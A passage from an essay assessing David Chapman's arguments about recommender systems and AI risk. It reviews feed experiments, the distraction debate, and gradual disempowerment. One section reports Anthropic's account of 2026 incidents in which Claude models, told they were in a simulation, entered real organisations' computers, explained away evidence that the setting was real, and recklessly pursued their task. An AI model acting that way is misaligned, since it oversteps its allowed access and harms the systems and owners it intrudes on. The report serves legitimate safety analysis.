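Chapman also says recommenders damage culture, and many people fear that they narrow tastes. David Holtz and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, a field experiment on about 900,000 Spotify users in 17 countries. Some users got podcast recommendations chosen to match their music listening. The others got the podcasts most popular in their demographic group.

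Personal recommendations increased podcast listening by about 29%. They also made each person's podcasts about 11.5% less varied, while variety across all users rose by about 6%, so people's listening narrowed in different directions. This contradicts the worry that recommenders make everyone listen to the same things, at least when the alternative is a list of hits. It fits better with Chapman's picture of a society whose members no longer share much. But listening only to true-crime podcasts, for example, isn't the same as joining a viral ideology, and the experiment doesn't show whether podcasts themselves got worse.

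### How far the evidence reaches along Chapman's chain

The evidence gets thinner with each step:

| Chapman's link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Recommenders use records of behaviour to predict reactions | Well established |
| The feed favours provocative material | Good evidence on Twitter/X and Bluesky, with some contrary results |
| People learn to produce such material | Plausible, but experiments on readers can't test it |
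| Viral ideologies form without a designer | A feed can shift opinions on current issues; no experiment has observed a new ideology forming |
| Institutions lose the ability to make sense of events | Untested |

These studies contradict a strong version of the argument, in which a ranked feed quickly makes its readers hate the other side and a chronological feed reverses the effect. The 2020 experiments found no such reversal, and Gauthier and colleagues found no change in hatred in either direction. None of the studies refutes an entire link in the argument.

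The experiments can't test the third link because they change the feeds of too few users. Suppose researchers give a calmer feed to one user in every 10,000. A politician who posts insults still has 99.99% of the old audience, and so has no reason to stop. If the platform changed everyone's feed, insults might stop working and the politician might write something else. Stray and colleagues suggest that such changes in what people write could matter even more than the other things their experiment missed, such as what people see on their phones. Milli and colleagues add that if users have already learned to write for the algorithm, chronological feeds are full of the same material, so comparing them with algorithmic feeds will understate the damage.

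*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates giving everyone on a platform a chronological feed. It estimates that the change would reduce retweets by 1.5 per user on average and spread attention more evenly across the accounts people already follow. The simulated effects come entirely from redistributing attention within existing relationships, so the simulation can't show whether people would start to write differently.

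Effects on ideologies and institutions are even harder to study with experiments, since these change over years and involve people who may never open the app. Iyer and Schroeder point out that nobody can randomly assign entire communities to use or avoid a platform for a long time. The nearest substitute would be for a company to change its ranking in some countries well before others, so that researchers could compare what happened to politics in each. They would need to know exactly what changed and when, which platforms seldom disclose. Bagchi and colleagues note that the public doesn't know the timing or effects of most of the 63 emergency changes of 2020.

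## Chapman's case for attending to present systems before superintelligence

Chapman wants people to deal with existing AI first, although he accepts that a future superintelligence might kill everyone. His argument has four steps:

1. Most apocalyptic scenarios involve Scary AI, which would differ in kind from today's AI. Nobody can explain clearly what would make it exceptionally dangerous.
2. The extreme scenarios are possible all the same, but nobody has any idea how to prevent them.
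3. A superintelligence would be dangerous only as far as its intelligence gave it power, so it makes more sense to guard against particular powers.
4. Some AI systems already do harm, and there are practical ways to reduce it, so people should start there.

Chapman takes the possibility of extinction seriously. In the book's introduction, he says that people have thought up a few dozen reasonably plausible scenarios in which AI turns out badly, and none in which it turns out well. He concludes that people should shut AI down unless they can find a specific beneficial path and have some confidence in it, which is more than many people who work on extinction risk ask for.

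### What would make Scary AI different

In a summary on Arnold's podcast, Chapman says that confusion about Scary AI "draws attention away from risks of existing and near-future technologies". He rejects most of the features that might distinguish it. He sets aside mind-like features and thinks that speculation about what an autonomous AI would want relies on simplistic theories of motivation. In a Fluidity summary, he says that all three words in "artificial general intelligence", the usual name for the future threat, mislead people who are trying to understand the risks.

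Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about superintelligence, answers in an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking that AIs are "grown rather than crafted". Engineers run a training process that adjusts a huge number of a model's internal values until it performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The resulting model sometimes does things that nobody asked for or wanted. Soares thinks this can seem cute while models are too weak to get far, but that it would become deadly if companies kept making them smarter by the same method.

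Chapman could accept most of this, since he also complains that nobody understands how current AI works. But according to this answer, the danger comes from how much an AI can do, not from a different kind of AI. That supports Chapman's suspicion that there is no special ingredient. It also makes his order of priorities harder to defend, because if future AI is a stronger version of present AI, research into why present models do unwanted things helps with both.

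### Fear power, not intelligence

According to Fluidity's *Fear Power, Not Intelligence* (2023), superintelligence "should scare us only insofar as it grants superpowers". A brilliant program would threaten nobody if it could only play chess, but a stupid one in charge of missiles might kill millions. Chapman therefore suggests working out which powers an AI could plausibly get and protecting against the specific harms each would allow.

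People who expect superintelligence to be overwhelmingly powerful often argue that humans are more intelligent and far more powerful than chimpanzees, so something more intelligent than humans should be more powerful still. Chapman replies that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Powerful technologies began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution, and the industrial revolution almost certainly didn't happen because people had become innately more intelligent.

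This is a good objection to the idea that intelligence alone is enough, but less reassuring about AI. Chimpanzees given the same few thousand years wouldn't have built steam engines, so intelligence was presumably necessary, even if not sufficient. An AI also doesn't have to wait for culture to accumulate, because its developers train it on much of what humans have written.

Motherboard's *Superintelligence and fear mongering* holds that "intelligence confers power", the opposite of Chapman's view. It defines intelligence as the ability to acquire and use effective means to an end. On that definition, greater intelligence brings greater power almost automatically, but a government can't use the definition to predict which powers would arrive or how quickly. Chapman's approach at least gives people something to do, but they can guard only against powers they have thought of, and a superintelligence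 might find others.

Computer security is the clearest example of the approach. Chapman points out in a Fluidity summary that breaking into computers is a key source of power in many AI doom scenarios. He says break-ins are easy now because hardly anyone has an incentive to take security seriously. Fixing this would help against both a superintelligence and ordinary criminals, so nobody has to settle the argument about superintelligence before starting.

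### Why start with the smaller disaster

A common objection to putting extinction second is that extinction would be so much worse than anything else. *Big bang, low bar* makes this point in reply to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Chapman doesn't make the editorial's mistake, since he wants people to take extinction seriously, but he still needs a reason to work on something smaller.

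His reason is that nobody knows how to prevent the extreme scenarios. One way to see how much depends on this is to estimate what a given amount of work would achieve:

expected lives saved = chance of the disaster × number of deaths × share of the risk that the work removes

Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people and a 10% chance of causing a disaster that kills 100 million. The expected deaths are 80 million from extinction and 10 million from the smaller disaster, so extinction looks eight times as important. But if the same amount of work could remove either 1% of the extinction risk or 10% of the smaller risk, it would save an expected 0.8 million lives in the first case and 1 million in the second, and Chapman's priorities would be right. If that work could remove 2% of the extinction risk, it would save an expected 1.6 million lives, and he would be wrong.

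These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. They also leave out the future generations that extinction would prevent, which many people who worry about superintelligence count as most of the loss. Someone who agrees with them would have to think work to prevent extinction was almost completely useless to prefer Chapman's order.

Some readers on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people worry about superintelligence, think Chapman is too pessimistic about that work. One of them accepted much of the book, and agreed that a scenario in which an AI rapidly improves itself, solves physics in seconds and releases lethal nanomachines involves too many leaps. This reader also doubted that even an engineered virus would kill everyone, but found Chapman too quick to dismiss alignment theory as abstract and unconcerned with plausibility. The reader thought this dismissal was a distortion,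 though it might help to sell AI safety to people who dislike extreme pessimism.

Another LessWrong reader rejected Chapman's claim that there are no scenarios with good outcomes. The reader placed some hope in the "natural abstraction hypothesis", roughly the idea that very different minds tend to learn the same basic concepts. If it is true, an AI may already have something close to the human concept of harm, for example, and researchers would have less to teach it. The hypothesis may be false, but it is at least an idea about how to prevent the extreme scenarios, and Chapman says no such ideas exist.

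### Remedies for Mooglebook

Chapman proposes several practical measures, and three of them bear most directly on recommenders.

Ending digital surveillance would deprive recommenders of the records they use to predict reactions. Chapman thinks both technical and political approaches are feasible. The Fluidity notes link to guides to online security and to campaigns for privacy laws in the United States and Europe. They also suggest installing a blocker in the browser, which the FBI recommends as protection against criminals.

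The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy* (2025) explains why surveillance is hard to reverse. It calls AI a "surveillance ratchet", after the device that turns in only one direction. A company needs data about many people to make inferences about any of them. It can then sell the data to others who want to make their own inferences, so demand for data keeps growing. If this is right, privacy-minded individuals won't achieve much alone. A blocker can stop outside companies from tracking someone across the web, but it can't stop a platform from recording what they do in its own app. It would take a law to stop platforms from keeping those records or using them for ranking, and such a law would also make harmless recommendations worse, such as those for music.

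Chapman wants people to spurn artificial ideology, which means noticing when they are picking up a viral ideology from their feeds and resisting it. This is meant to stop provocative posts from turning into mass movements, and people can do it without waiting for a company or a government. But most people will find it easier to spot an artificial ideology among their opponents than in themselves, and one person who stops sharing furious posts barely changes anyone else's feed. The remedy would work best on politicians, journalists and heavy posters, who also have the most to lose by giving up an audience.

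The third remedy, a bad public image for AI, is meant to cut its funding. In Fluidity's *AI Is Net Harmful, and, A Negative Public Image For AI* (2024), Chapman says most funding for AI research comes from the advertising industry. He suspects advertising companies pay for it mainly to look good and so offset the obvious harm they do. If AI became embarrassing, they would lose that reason to fund it.

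This is the weakest of the three as a remedy for Mooglebook. A platform may fund a glamorous research laboratory to improve its image, but it runs a recommender because engagement brings in advertising money, and it would still want that money even if everyone hated AI. Other companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, sell AI as a product, so they have their own reason to develop it.

AI has also already acquired much of the bad image. Axios' *The AI perception bubble* (2026) describes how viewers accused the YouTuber Hank Green of using AI to write a script, which he denied. People who criticised creators for going on a luxury retreat paid for by OpenAI cited AI's effects on the environment and jobs, and the power of the companies. These complaints are about chatbots and the firms that make them, not about YouTube's recommender, through which many of Green's viewers presumably found his video.

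A bad image could still help by making regulation popular, so Chapman's emphasis on present harms may be good tactics. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction haven't mobilised the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the threat to their own lives. Concern rises when the harms are closer, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people to check this. Chapman's subject falls somewhere between the two, because almost everyone is familiar with an infuriating feed, but the collapse of institutions is nearly as remote from daily life as extinction.

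### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Chapman blames confusion for drawing attention away from existing systems, while others blame the AI industry. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with cigarette makers. After several American tobacco executives met in New York in December 1953, their industry responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead warn that their products could one day wipe out civilisation, which makes present harms look small and lets the companies claim that only they can control what they have made.

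Kayser-Bril argues mostly from the timing of events. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. That September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the industry's warning about extinction and praised the voluntary rules companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

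These events fit a deliberate strategy, but they also fit sincere fear among competitors, since a company that paused alone would fall behind. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives saw how well the message worked than that they agreed on it in secret. An industry strategy also doesn't explain people like Soares, who wants the companies to stop. One detail in the article does help Chapman, because it shows the platforms still using the tobacco industry's old defence when feeds are blamed for harm. In a March 2026 court case about addictive design, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the products.

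Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim in three online survey experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

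Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great the impact would be. The headlines about extinction did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, ratings of present harms should have fallen compared with the control group:

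| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | First | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| Capability (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1–10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

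Researchers usually count a p-value below 0.05 as statistically significant, and the adjustment accounts for the large number of comparisons. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in perceived impact, which narrowly missed significance and didn't recur in the larger third experiment. The one clearly significant effect is in the opposite direction. In every group of the third experiment, people also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that the present harms were more likely.

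*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, presents the result as welcome evidence that worrying about one danger of AI doesn't make people worry less about another. The post notes that Hoes had called the extinction scenarios "sci-fi doom" when she announced the study, so any bias of hers would probably have favoured the opposite result. Gilardi similarly says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate about AI risks shouldn't be "either-or".

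The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary people forget about bias or job losses. They can't show the effect of years of such headlines, and they measured concern, which isn't limited in the way working hours and money are. A researcher who spends the year on superintelligence can't also spend it on recommenders, and a parliament has limited time for bills. Kayser-Bril is writing about politicians, and Chapman addresses his practical advice partly to funders, governments and AI safety organisations. Hoes and Gilardi didn't study any of these groups, so their results don't rule out that a focus on superintelligence diverts money and legislative time from present systems.

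Even there, the trade-off is smaller than it looks. Better computer security would address both dangers, and a scandal about present AI might lead a parliament to spend more time on AI of every kind.

### The incidents of 2026

Harm by AI agents acting on their own was mostly speculation when Chapman published the book in 2023, but by September 2026 it had happened. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described four incidents in which its models entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected to the internet.

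Anthropic at first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. After closer study, it concluded that the models were also misaligned. They tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real, and they recklessly pursued their assigned task even when this could do harm. However, Anthropic found no goals beyond the task and no attempts to hide anything, and it thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

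The incidents support some of what Chapman wrote. An agent can do damage without any ambition of its own, and the power that mattered was access to computers, which he had singled out as needing protection. But the incidents also make his distinction between present and speculative systems less clear. Anyone who follows his advice to start with present harms now has to include autonomous agents, which the AI safety community was worrying about long before the incidents happened.

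This research also gives some reason to doubt his claim that nobody has any idea how to prevent the extreme scenarios. In a simulated version of one test, the worst-behaved model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic also found that extra alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. This is progress on a milder version of the problem, though 30% is still a lot. Anthropic also admits that its pre-release checks had not detected misalignment this severe. Nobody knows whether the same methods would work on an AI much cleverer than the people testing it.

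### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) links Chapman's concern to the fear of extinction. It describes how people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, without a sudden AI takeover. Governments need people to pay taxes and serve in armies, and companies need them as workers, so both have some reason to keep people reasonably content. If AI did all of this work, that reason would weaken, and voting or striking might no longer achieve much.

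In an interview with Wilbin about this argument, David Duvenaud compares humanity to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections, and could see what was happening. Nobody overthrew them, but they still mostly missed out on the new source of wealth.

Recommenders are an early case of this. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes a 2019 warning by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that machine learning will make people better at getting "what we can measure", and that this could cause a slow catastrophe. A platform can measure replies and viewing time to the second, but it has no comparable measure of whether its users understand the world better than they did last year. The paper also cites an account by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which competition pushes institutions to hand over control because automated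 institutions work faster. Similarly, a platform would lose users if it alone turned off its ranking.

Chapman's Mooglebook, however, depends on people, whereas gradual disempowerment becomes dangerous when AI no longer depends on them for anything. Mooglebook could leave a society full of furious participants, while gradual disempowerment could make participation irrelevant.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Chapman doesn't need that assumption, since he thinks existing systems could already cause a disaster. But if progress stopped, governments and companies would still need people, who would keep much of the bargaining power that gradual disempowerment would take away and could use it to make platforms change their feeds.
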